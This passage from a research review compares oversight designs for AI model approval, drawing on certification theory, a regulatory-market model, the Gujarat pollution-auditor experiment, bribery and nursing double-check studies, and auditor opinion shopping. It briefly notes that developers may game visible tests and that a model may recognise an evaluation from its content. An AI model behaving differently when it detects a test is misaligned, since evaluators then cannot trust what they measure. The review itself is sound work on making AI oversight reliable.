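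### Hidden refusals and second attempts

Farhi and colleagues ask what happens if buyers are rational but cannot see refusals. Products in their model are of high, low or "abysmal" quality, and the seller does not know which. Upper-tier certifiers approve only high-quality products, while lower-tier certifiers also approve low-quality ones. A seller can go straight to the lower tier, or try the upper tier first and move down after a refusal. A refusal delays the seller, and buyers may find out about it.

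Buyers know that some products in the lower tier have already failed in the upper one, so they trust the lower tier's approvals less. Suppose that half of all products that are not abysmal are high-quality, and that refusals never leak. If every seller goes straight to the lower tier, a product approved there has a 1 in 2 chance of being high-quality. If half of the sellers try the upper tier first, the chance falls to 1 in 3, and if all do, it falls to zero. The lower tier's weaker reputation gives more sellers a reason to try the upper tier first. Sellers are also more likely to do so if they are patient and refusals rarely leak.

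Requiring disclosure of refusals makes it riskier for sellers to try for the higher tier first. Farhi and colleagues found that disclosure never hurts sellers as a group but can leave buyers knowing less, because more products go straight to the lower tier and are never tested against the higher standard. They add that the case for disclosure would be stronger if buyers were naive.

That mixed result depends on assumptions that suit academic journals, their main example, better than safety reviews. In their model, every certifier reliably rejects abysmal products, and repeating the same kind of test always gives the same result. Hiding a refusal can therefore conceal that a product is mediocre, but not that it is dangerous. In the opening example, reviewers do pass some dangerous models, so disclosing refusals matters a great deal. If 20% of models are dangerous, a model approved by the most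 lenient reviewer has a 47% chance of being dangerous when the other two have refused it, compared with 7.7% when their decisions are unknown.

Certifiers are unlikely to disclose refusals voluntarily, because applicants would go elsewhere. Farhi and colleagues attribute this secrecy to sellers choosing their certifiers, whether or not sellers also pay them. In 2009, for example, the College Board began letting applicants to US universities withhold some of their scores on its SAT entrance test. The ACT, a rival test, had long had a similar policy, and Stanford's head of admissions asked whether the College Board feared losing market share.

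### Reviewers who rely on one another

Conjunctive approval prevents developers from choosing among a fixed set of reviewers, but it may lead those reviewers to work less hard. Three reviewers who each catch half of dangerous models, and err independently, together miss 12.5% of them, while one careful reviewer who catches 90% misses only 10%. But the panel does worse than the careful reviewer only if each member's catch rate falls below about 54%. If each catches 70%, the three together miss only 2.7%.

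*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, shows how free-riding could cause such a fall. When a monitoring team gains a member, the others make less effort. Whether the team becomes less reliable depends on how much work each member saves by relaxing slightly. If it is a lot, they relax only slightly and the larger team is still more reliable. Otherwise, they may relax so much that the team becomes less reliable.

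For example, suppose each reviewer loses 0.9 units if a dangerous model gets through, and catching such models with probability a takes a²/2 units of effort. A lone reviewer does best by setting a at 0.9. With two reviewers under conjunctive approval, one reviewer's effort matters only if the other misses the danger, so each sets a = 0.9 × (1 − a), or about 0.47. Together they miss 28% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for the lone reviewer. Three reviewers each catch 36% and together miss 26%.

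The same reviewers would do even worse under disjunctive approval. If both review the model and one approval is enough, a refusal blocks the model only if the other reviewer refuses too. Each then wants to work only 0.9 times as hard as the other, so the only stable outcome is that neither makes any effort.

Holding each reviewer responsible for its own mistakes is a better remedy than removing reviewers. If a reviewer lost the 0.9 units whenever it passed a dangerous model, even one that another reviewer then blocked, each would again catch 90% of dangerous models. Three reviewers would together miss only 0.1%. This would require someone to establish that the blocked model was dangerous, or to test reviewers with planted faults.

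Ting (2003) objected in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work on duplicate government agencies took the agencies' behaviour as given. In Ting's model, a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies then choose their policies or effort, and they may not share the leader's aims. Such disagreement limits the free-riding argument, which assumes that each agency wants the task done. An agency that opposes the goal may do little even when it works alone, so a second agency with different views can be worth having.

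The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the argument to security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts were urging the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the danger because they might all fail for the same reason, leave the work to one another, or encourage people to take more risks. One of them might also be secretly helping the attackers. AI reviewers with deep access to an unreleased model pose a similar risk, since each is another possible source of a leak.

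Later work suggests that these dangers are real but not equally serious. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common failures could make the system backfire, while shirking mainly made it less efficient and worsened the common failures. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* replied to Sagan that a larger force can also contain a traitor better, because it has enough people to ensure that nobody is alone at a critical point. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. None of this work measures how much reviewers reduce their effort, which is a question for experiments on double checking.

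Developers adjust their effort too. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model a government agency whose overseer can only veto its proposals and sees only some of its work. Oversight can improve the proposals, but the agency shifts too much effort toward the work the overseer can see. An AI developer facing a veto could likewise put more work into documents and test scores than into less visible safety measures. Adding reviewers who look at different parts of the work would reduce this distortion.

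### A market of private regulators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which overseers and AI developers respond to each other. The government sets safety targets, and each company must use a licensed private regulator to show that it meets them. Approval is formally disjunctive because a company needs only one regulator, but the model matches companies to regulators, so companies cannot shop around.

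Regulators move first. A high-quality regulator pays for good tests and talent and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6. A low-quality regulator saves the money and catches no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only under a high-quality regulator.

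In the model, pairs of companies race to develop a new AI capability. If both are safe, each has an even chance of winning the prize. An unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast and normally beats a safe one, but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that makes it lose the prize. Against a safe rival and with no detection, it can expect 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of the prize per unit of time, compared with 0.5 if it were safe. A high-quality regulator slows down the unsafe companies it catches, which brings this figure below 0.5. The example falls in the paper's "dilemma zone", where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition makes them unsafe. At this speed advantage, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%.

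A regulator must pay one unit for good tests, so it needs a reason to buy them. A flat government payment would not help, since low-quality regulators would receive it too. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A "bounty" pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, while a "vigilant" incentive pays all regulators but takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's net profits are as follows.

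| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant, high-quality regulator | Vigilant, low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because it pays nothing for deterrence. If companies behave well whenever they face a high-quality regulator, that regulator has nobody to catch and cannot recover its costs. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies in the dilemma zone remain unsafe. A bounty may also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. Under the vigilant incentive, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment because its companies are safe, while the low-quality one loses it. In general, investing in quality pays if

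g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where g is the payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before it, and p_l is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. In the example, g must exceed 1. If low-quality regulators caught half of unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33.

The government also has to find out what the regulators missed. If it discovered only half of the misses, the payment in the example would have to be more than 2 instead of more than 1, because a low-quality regulator would keep its money half the time. Bova and colleagues therefore see regulatory markets as a complement to government monitoring of AI companies.

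Even the vigilant incentive does not keep every regulator at high quality. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, which mostly copy whoever is doing better, some companies drift into always being safe. A low-quality regulator then earns 1.2 units and a high-quality one only 0.2, so regulators cut their spending and unsafe behaviour can return. A larger payment makes this less common, but it also lets strict regulators persist where the risk is low and society would gain more from speed.

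Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator with the same detection rate would eliminate unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but would also slow down many companies outside it. A market of private regulators does better overall when nobody knows how large the risks are, because private regulators stop investing where they cannot deter companies. This advantage matters less if disasters also harm people outside the companies. If that harm is as large as 20% of the benefit of getting new AI capabilities early, the market brings greater gains, but excessive regulation is no longer an important concern. Direct regulation may therefore be better for models that could cause a catastrophe.

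Companies that behave well only under a high-quality regulator would have a strong incentive to choose a low-quality one if they could. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably, and warn that these payments could outweigh anything the government offers. They suggest that having many regulators would make it harder for a company to collude with most of them, but if one approval is enough, the company has to win over only one regulator. Their case for the vigilant incentive is therefore strongest if someone other than the company assigns the regulator.

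## Experiments on assigned auditors and double checking

In Bova and colleagues' model, private regulators work best if someone other than the company they regulate assigns them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried such an arrangement with pollution auditors and measured how accurate their reports were. Experiments on bribery and studies of hospital medication instead examine whether it helps to require approval from two people rather than one.

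### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit with the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and recommends improvements. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. It could choose any certified firm, so it only had to find one lenient firm to get a favorable report.

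As safeguards, the system let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and allowed its certificate to be revoked for filing false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At such prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

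The researchers and the regulator tested an alternative in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system as a control group. Each treatment plant had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

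Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports from both groups with independent readings.

| Measure | Plant chooses and pays auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and back-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
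| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The first row gives false reports as the share of readings within the limit in the audits minus the share in the back-checks. At control plants, these shares were almost 85% and 56%. If auditors rarely reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, they passed about 65% of the readings that broke a limit at control plants and about 14% at treatment plants. The new arrangement thus cut the rate of false approvals by more than three quarters.

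Around three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, which could distort the comparison. After Duflo and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for this, false reports still fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 before the adjustment.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at treatment plants than at control plants. The difference is in the same direction when the comparison also accounts for the back-checks, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The false reports therefore seem to have come mainly from the auditors' incentives, which stricter competence tests for a licence would not have changed.

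### What the plants did in response

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. In the control group, 57% of readings were within the legal limits. The share in the treatment group was less than three percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

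Emissions fell without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and many of them remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average effect also depends on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping the highest readings reduces the effect to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

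Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to be expensive. An independent AI evaluator may have less effect if its findings have no consequences for the developer.

The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

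### Why the parts of the package can't be separated

The experiment changed how plants got their auditors, who paid the auditors, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their work. The sample was too small to test each change on its own, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have achieved little alone. Assigned auditors might still have skipped measurements if the fee did not cover them. With central payment alone, plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor, and with back-checks alone, auditors could still have won business by being lenient.

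The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it began only in the second year. Pollution levels in the treatment group's audit reports then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group's. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so other changes between the two years could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a reading back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

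No comparable evidence isolates the effect of assigning auditors. An AI law that let a public body choose the auditor, but let the developer negotiate the fee and required no one to check the results, would copy only part of the package tested in the experiment. Each plant also had only one auditor, so the experiment shows what can happen when the overseer no longer depends on the plant, but not how many overseers should have to approve.

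Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own research network. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

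### Two officials and one bribe

Many organisations try to prevent bribery with the four-eyes principle, a small-scale form of conjunctive approval that requires at least two people to approve a transaction. If a bribe works on one official 25% of the time, it should work on both of two officials who decide independently only about 6% of the time.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found the opposite in an experiment with 192 participants in Munich. A participant playing a briber could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted then chose whether to deliver a favour that cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost other people 24. In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two officials had to agree. If the two disagreed, they learned each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed,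 they could exchange messages for a minute before a final vote, in which either could block the deal.

Over ten rounds, corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two officials who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who had to split it. The differences were statistically significant, although the main comparison involved only 40 groups.

Part of this increase may have little to do with honesty. In any single round, a selfish official does best by taking the bribe and giving nothing in return, which Schikora counted as a failed deal. Pairs appear to have been better at recognising that delivering the favour would bring more bribes later. Their messages also suggested that arguments about profit displaced concern for others. Giving several people a veto offers little protection against corruption if they all gain from the deal.

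Communication may also have mattered. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested this with 177 participants at the University of Passau. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which worked only if both accepted. Half a minute of online chat before the decision greatly changed how often the two officials agreed, but hardly changed how often individual officials accepted (50% without chat, 52% with it).

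| Officials' decisions on a bribe | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 25% | 41% |
| One accepts, one refuses | 50% | 21% |
| Both refuse | 25% | 38% |

Without chat, both officials accepted exactly as often as expected if they decided independently (0.50 × 0.50). With chat, they did so about as often as if they had shared a single verdict 56% of the time and decided independently otherwise. If one acceptance had been enough (disjunctive approval) and the officials had behaved the same way, chat would instead have reduced the share of bribes that succeeded from 75% to 62%. Talking can therefore weaken conjunctive approval without making any individual more lenient.

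Horten's experiment is weak evidence by itself, because it was a student project that paid participants in snacks and drinks, and its statistical test treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent. But its result may help explain an apparent conflict among earlier experiments. In a study in China and Germany, Frank and colleagues had groups of three act as bribers and officials, let them communicate within their groups, and found no reduction in corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two bribers to agree before paying a bribe and did not let them talk. This requirement reduced bribes over repeated rounds but had no effect when participants played only once. Their experiment also differed from Schikora's in placing the second person on the briber's side, so communication may not fully explain why the two results differed.

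People may also feel less responsible for wrongdoing that they share. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) used games with equivalent outcomes and found that participants were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs two willing people, than in embezzlement, which needs only one. This suggests that adding a second approval to AI oversight can do harm if it lets each reviewer feel less responsible. The risk is greatest if the reviewers also have a common interest in approving, for example because they depend on the same developer for work or access.

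### Second checks on hospital wards

Nurses who check each other's work usually have nothing to gain from letting an error through. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug and its dose before giving it to a patient, especially if the drug is dangerous. Either nurse can stop an incorrect dose, so the arrangement works like conjunctive approval.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checking led to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. It rated three of the studies as high-quality, and only one of those showed a reduction in errors. NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) notes that only seven of the 13 tested whether double checking was associated with errors, and that five relied at least partly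 on self-reports or incident reports, which can miss errors.

One older comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second prevented only about 29% of the errors that the first missed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the researchers doubted that such a small difference was clinically important. Studies cited in Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) found that double checks in community pharmacies caught errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, and that about half of these errors were potentially significant. But these counts do not show how many errors would have occurred under single checking, since the first person may be less careful when someone else will check.

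How nurses carry out the second check may explain some of the disappointing results. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), researchers watched 298 nurses treat more than 1,500 patients on children's wards. The nurses almost always performed the required double checks, but rarely did so independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already had information from the first, such as the dose. Compared with single checking, primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 medications.

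The study was observational, so it could miss some benefit if nurses double-checked the drugs that were easiest to get wrong. It also provides little evidence about independent checks, because there were so few of them. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's units, describes primed checks as "performative at best". Nurses had too little time to do the checks separately, and some saw no point in repeating them for a familiar patient whose dose had not changed. A systematic review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers.

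The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, agrees that high-quality studies are lacking, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends using independent checks judiciously. That seems reasonable for a few dangerous drugs, since the null results mainly concern checks that were not independent. These results are stronger evidence against requiring a second signature on everything, which takes time nurses need to do the important checks properly.

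### How far the results apply to AI

Because a lottery divided the plants, Duflo and colleagues could attribute the difference in false reports to the new arrangement. Existing AI evaluations do not allow this kind of attribution. The Gujarat results are good evidence that reviewers who depend on a client can distort their findings, and that changing their incentives can make the same firms more honest. The size of the effect is a poor guide to AI, because the old audit system in Gujarat was so corrupt that it left unusual room for improvement.

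Back-checks worked because a pollution reading has a right answer that a second laboratory can find. Some AI tests can be checked in the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks, another team can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. Rerunning tests alone cannot settle whether the model is safe enough to release, because that depends on how people will use it, how well the safeguards will hold and how much risk is acceptable. Two careful reviewers can disagree about this, and a year without a disaster would not prove that the more lenient one was right.

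An accuracy bonus could therefore backfire for overall risk judgements. If a reviewer earned more by agreeing with a second reviewer, it would have a reason to predict the other's opinion and use the same methods, which would increase shared error. Back-checking only the measurements behind a verdict would be safer. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could similarly give reviewers a model with a planted fault. The regulator would then know the right answer, although a reviewer that finds planted faults might still miss unfamiliar ones.

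Another difficulty is that plants in both groups knew when the auditor would come and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. A model that can recognise a test poses a similar problem, but leaving the test unannounced is a less reliable remedy than it is for plants, because the model may recognise the test from its content.

The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to repeat the Gujarat experiment. A lottery among five companies would reveal little, because one unusual company could determine the result. Regulators could instead randomise within companies, assigning evaluators for some tests and letting the developer choose them for others. Frequent reassignment would waste time if each evaluator needed months to learn a company's systems. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors of complex businesses might stay for longer than a year.

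Researchers could test double checking of AI models more easily. They could give pairs of reviewers the same model with planted faults, show half of the second reviewers the first reviewer's conclusions, and have the rest work without them. If the results resembled those from hospital wards, the second reviewers who saw the conclusions would find few additional faults.

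## Statistical studies of company audits and credit ratings

A listed company must have one audit firm give an opinion on its yearly accounts, and it can usually choose among several firms. Approval is therefore disjunctive across those firms, even though the company deals with only one at a time. Researchers have records of thousands of such companies, but the companies chose their own auditors, so a favourable opinion may reflect either a lenient auditor or a healthy company.

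An opinion is favourable, or "clean", if the auditor considers the accounts fair and adds no serious warning. The most common unfavourable opinion is the going-concern opinion, which warns that the company may not survive the coming year. This warning can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. Managers who expect one can sound out other audit firms, replace their auditor before the opinion is due, or threaten to do so. They can also shop for a favourable opinion by keeping their present auditor, if a replacement would be less lenient.

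Outsiders can usually see only that a company changed auditors. In 2009, for example, Overstock.com replaced PwC with Grant Thornton and soon afterwards replaced Grant Thornton with KPMG. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) reports that investors suspected opinion shopping. But counting such changes cannot show how common opinion shopping is. Companies in financial trouble receive more unfavourable opinions and also change auditors more often, so the two would be correlated even if no company shopped for opinions.

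Comparing opinions before and after a switch does not solve the problem. Several US studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that companies that switched after a bad opinion did not get better ones from their new auditors, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile. But a company in serious trouble may get a warning from any auditor, so switching could have improved its chances even if it still got a bad opinion. The comparison also leaves out every company that kept a lenient auditor.

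### The opinion a company would otherwise have received

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, compared each company's decision to keep or replace its auditor with the opinion it could have expected if it had done the opposite. Let P₀ be the chance of an unfavourable opinion if the company keeps its auditor, and P₁ the chance if it hires a new one. A company that shops for a favourable opinion will dismiss its auditor when P₀ is greater than P₁ and keep it otherwise.

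Nobody can observe both opinions for the same company in the same year, so Lennox estimated them in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to all the companies, including those that kept their auditors. The model predicts unfavourable opinions from the previous year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new. It allows new auditors to respond differently to a company's history.
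2. Use the model to calculate P₀ and P₁ for every company, by treating its auditor first as retained and then as new. One of the two describes what the company did, and the other what it could have done.
3. Test whether the difference, P₀ − P₁, predicts which companies dismiss their auditors, after allowing for size, growth and financial trouble. If companies choose auditors without regard to the coming opinion, it should not.

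Lennox applied this method to UK companies from 1988 to 1994 and found that the difference predicted switches. The companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to switch.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, repeated the test on US data from 1996 to 1998, with 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. The sample leaves out cases in which the auditor resigned, since the company had not chosen to switch. Again, companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when a new one would probably be more favourable.

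The gain came almost entirely from companies whose previous opinion was unfavourable. New auditors were less likely than old ones to give these companies another unfavourable opinion, but slightly more likely to give one to companies whose previous opinion was clean. Other things equal, Lennox's estimates imply that a company with an unfavourable previous opinion and a 60% chance of another could cut that chance to about 33% by switching, while a company with a clean previous opinion and a 3% chance of an unfavourable one would raise it to about 4.4%.

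Lennox attributed 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. On average, these reduced the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points, while the other 686 raised it by 1.7 points. Across all the dismissals, the average reduction was less than two points, which explains why comparisons before and after a switch had shown so little effect.

These figures also suggest that dismissals suppressed few warnings. An 18-point reduction in 142 cases means companies avoided about 26 unfavourable opinions over three years, while auditors issued 1,321. The estimate does not include warnings that companies avoided by keeping a lenient auditor or threatening a strict one.

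The 17% includes every dismissal that improved the company's predicted chances, whatever the motive, so it does not show how many companies were shopping for a better opinion. Some companies that only wanted lower fees would have improved their chances by luck, and lower fees were the most common reason among the 163 companies that gave one. The predictions also depend heavily on the previous opinion, and managers may fall out with an auditor who criticised them and replace it without expecting the next one to be more lenient. Lennox could not control for circumstances missing from the data, such as a privately secured rescue loan, which might both lead a company to change auditors and justify a better opinion.

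The timing of the dismissals makes shopping more plausible. Companies in the shopping group dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. Companies that waited longer would have had a better idea of what the auditor was going to write. Lennox suggests the dismissals could also be late because a late change leaves the new auditor less time to find problems, or because a compliant auditor takes longer to find.

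### Internal controls and local competition

After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors of US public companies to give an opinion on the internal controls meant to prevent errors in the accounts, as well as on the accounts themselves. An auditor who finds a "material weakness" that the company has not fixed by the end of the year must issue an adverse opinion. A "significant deficiency" is less serious and does not require one. Distinguishing between the two takes judgement, so honest auditors can disagree and companies can exploit the disagreement.

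*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) applied Lennox's method to these opinions. The sample covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, all for companies that began the year with one of the four largest audit firms. The company dismissed its auditor in 322 of them. Companies would have received adverse opinions more often if they had made different decisions about keeping or replacing their auditors.

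The study also measured competition in each metropolitan area, for instance by the gap between an auditor's share of local audit fees and that of its closest rival. When shopping was measured with predicted probabilities, the study found clear evidence of it in highly competitive areas and none in less competitive ones. When shopping was measured with the model's raw scores, it appeared in both. The evidence was weaker among companies that stayed with the four largest firms, which suggests that some shoppers were looking for a smaller auditor.

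Competition between auditors was not randomly assigned, so areas with many rival audit firms may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument that licensing more auditors can make approval easier to get.

Dismissals in the second half of the year were again more suspicious. The probability-based measure detected shopping among the 85 late dismissals but not among the 237 early ones, and 54% of the companies that switched late moved to an auditor outside the four largest, compared with 33% of those that switched early. An AI developer that replaces its evaluator shortly before a release may therefore deserve closer scrutiny than one that does so a year earlier.

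Reported material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year after the Act to 141 in 2011, and regulators suspected that auditors had become less rigorous. Newton and colleagues found that shopping was about equally strong in the earlier and later years of their sample, so an increase in shopping probably did not cause the fall. Shopping may still help explain some unreported weaknesses, since the shopping measure was also significant in 1,124 company-years in which the accounts turned out to be misstated but nobody had disclosed a weakness.

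Companies may also shop more for audit opinions when investors are optimistic. The American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping* summarises research that found this pattern for internal-control opinions. Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings makes a similar prediction for booms.

### Disagreement over going-concern opinions

Newton and colleagues found evidence that companies shopped for going-concern opinions before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but no sign that they still did so afterwards. They suggest that the new opinions on internal controls had become more important to companies. However, Choi and colleagues did find going-concern shopping after the Act, in a sample of 30,333 US company-years, 2,524 of which involved a change of auditor.

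The samples may explain the difference. Newton and colleagues studied companies that were larger, more profitable and less risky than average, and fewer than 1% of them received a going-concern opinion. Few had much to gain from avoiding one, so the sample was poorly suited to detecting this kind of shopping. Studying harmless AI models would likewise reveal little about how often developers shop for approval of dangerous ones.

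*Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* also found successful shopping, this time among financially distressed companies. It found that auditors of the companies that shopped more often failed to warn investors about a company that later collapsed, which is equivalent to a false approval. The extra errors were mainly among companies that had switched auditors to get a better opinion, not among those that had kept their auditors for the same reason.

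Research on 11,628 company-years at distressed US firms, described by the American Accounting Association, found patterns in when keeping or replacing an auditor improved a company's chance of avoiding a going-concern opinion. But making the better choice does not prove that a company was shopping for a favorable opinion, since a company choosing at random would make it half the time. The finding that predicted opinions help explain companies' choices is stronger evidence of shopping.

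### Lenient partners and lenient estimates

A company can also shop for a favorable opinion without leaving its audit firm. In China, audit reports name the partners in charge, so researchers can see when one replaces another. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, applied Lennox's method to Chinese companies and found that they influenced their audit firms' decisions to change the partner. Companies were more likely to succeed if they were economically important to the firm, and less likely if the firm was a partnership instead of a corporation.

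In Spain, by contrast, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found shopping between audit firms but not between partners, so the Chinese result may not apply elsewhere. That result still shows that assigning a developer to an evaluation firm may not be enough if the developer can influence which of the firm's staff lead the review.

A company may also want a favour other than a clean opinion, which studies that count only unfavourable opinions would miss. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that after switching auditors, companies made more and larger changes to accounting estimates that raised their reported income. Those that did so were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. In February 2026, Catholic University (2026) announced a study co-authored by Robert Felix on whether companies change auditors to avoid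 goodwill impairments, write-downs that can reveal that a company paid too much for an acquisition.

### When a second opinion is the better one

An auditor can also issue an unwarranted warning, and a company that leaves for this reason may get a more accurate opinion elsewhere. To distinguish companies that want a different honest view from those that want an auditor who will give in to pressure, Choi and colleagues looked at what happened after companies switched auditors. Companies in the shopping group later had to correct their accounts more often, made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can manipulate, and paid higher audit fees. This pattern suggests pressure, since an honest second opinion should not cost extra or lead to worse accounts.

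*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about US companies that switched between offices of the same audit firm. These companies did avoid going-concern opinions, but successful shopping was more common among those at low risk of bankruptcy. Successful shoppers tended to choose offices that rarely issued unnecessary warnings, and their later earnings reports were of higher quality than those of unsuccessful shoppers. The switches seem mostly to have prevented false refusals. Companies may have less scope to find a lenient office within one firm, because its offices share a reputation.

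Other evidence suggests that companies often switch auditors for reasons other than seeking leniency. According to Choi and colleagues, Smith suspected opinion shopping in only five of 139 switches that followed unfavourable opinions. Newton and colleagues cite work by Ettredge and others, who found that companies with adverse internal-control opinions were more likely to dismiss their auditors but tended to choose higher-quality replacements. A company has good reason to do this if it wants to convince investors that it has fixed its problems.

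New auditors may also be more favourable because they know less. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, a theoretical paper, predicts that clients who switch are more likely to receive favourable reports, even without opinion shopping, because auditors have different information about them. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (Lennox, 1998) found that switching made UK audit reports less accurate by replacing established auditors with less well-informed ones. Mandatory rotation, which forces companies to change auditors regularly, could therefore do harm. It also leaves the company free to choose the next auditor, and critics of a US rotation proposal, which regulators dropped in 2013, warned that companies could pass off opinion shopping as a compulsory change.

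### What disclosure and audit committees add

US companies must promptly report a change of auditor to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), along with any disagreements or unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. At the time of Lennox's US study, professional rules also required the outgoing auditor to notify the SEC independently, so that a company could not hide the change. British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change of auditor.

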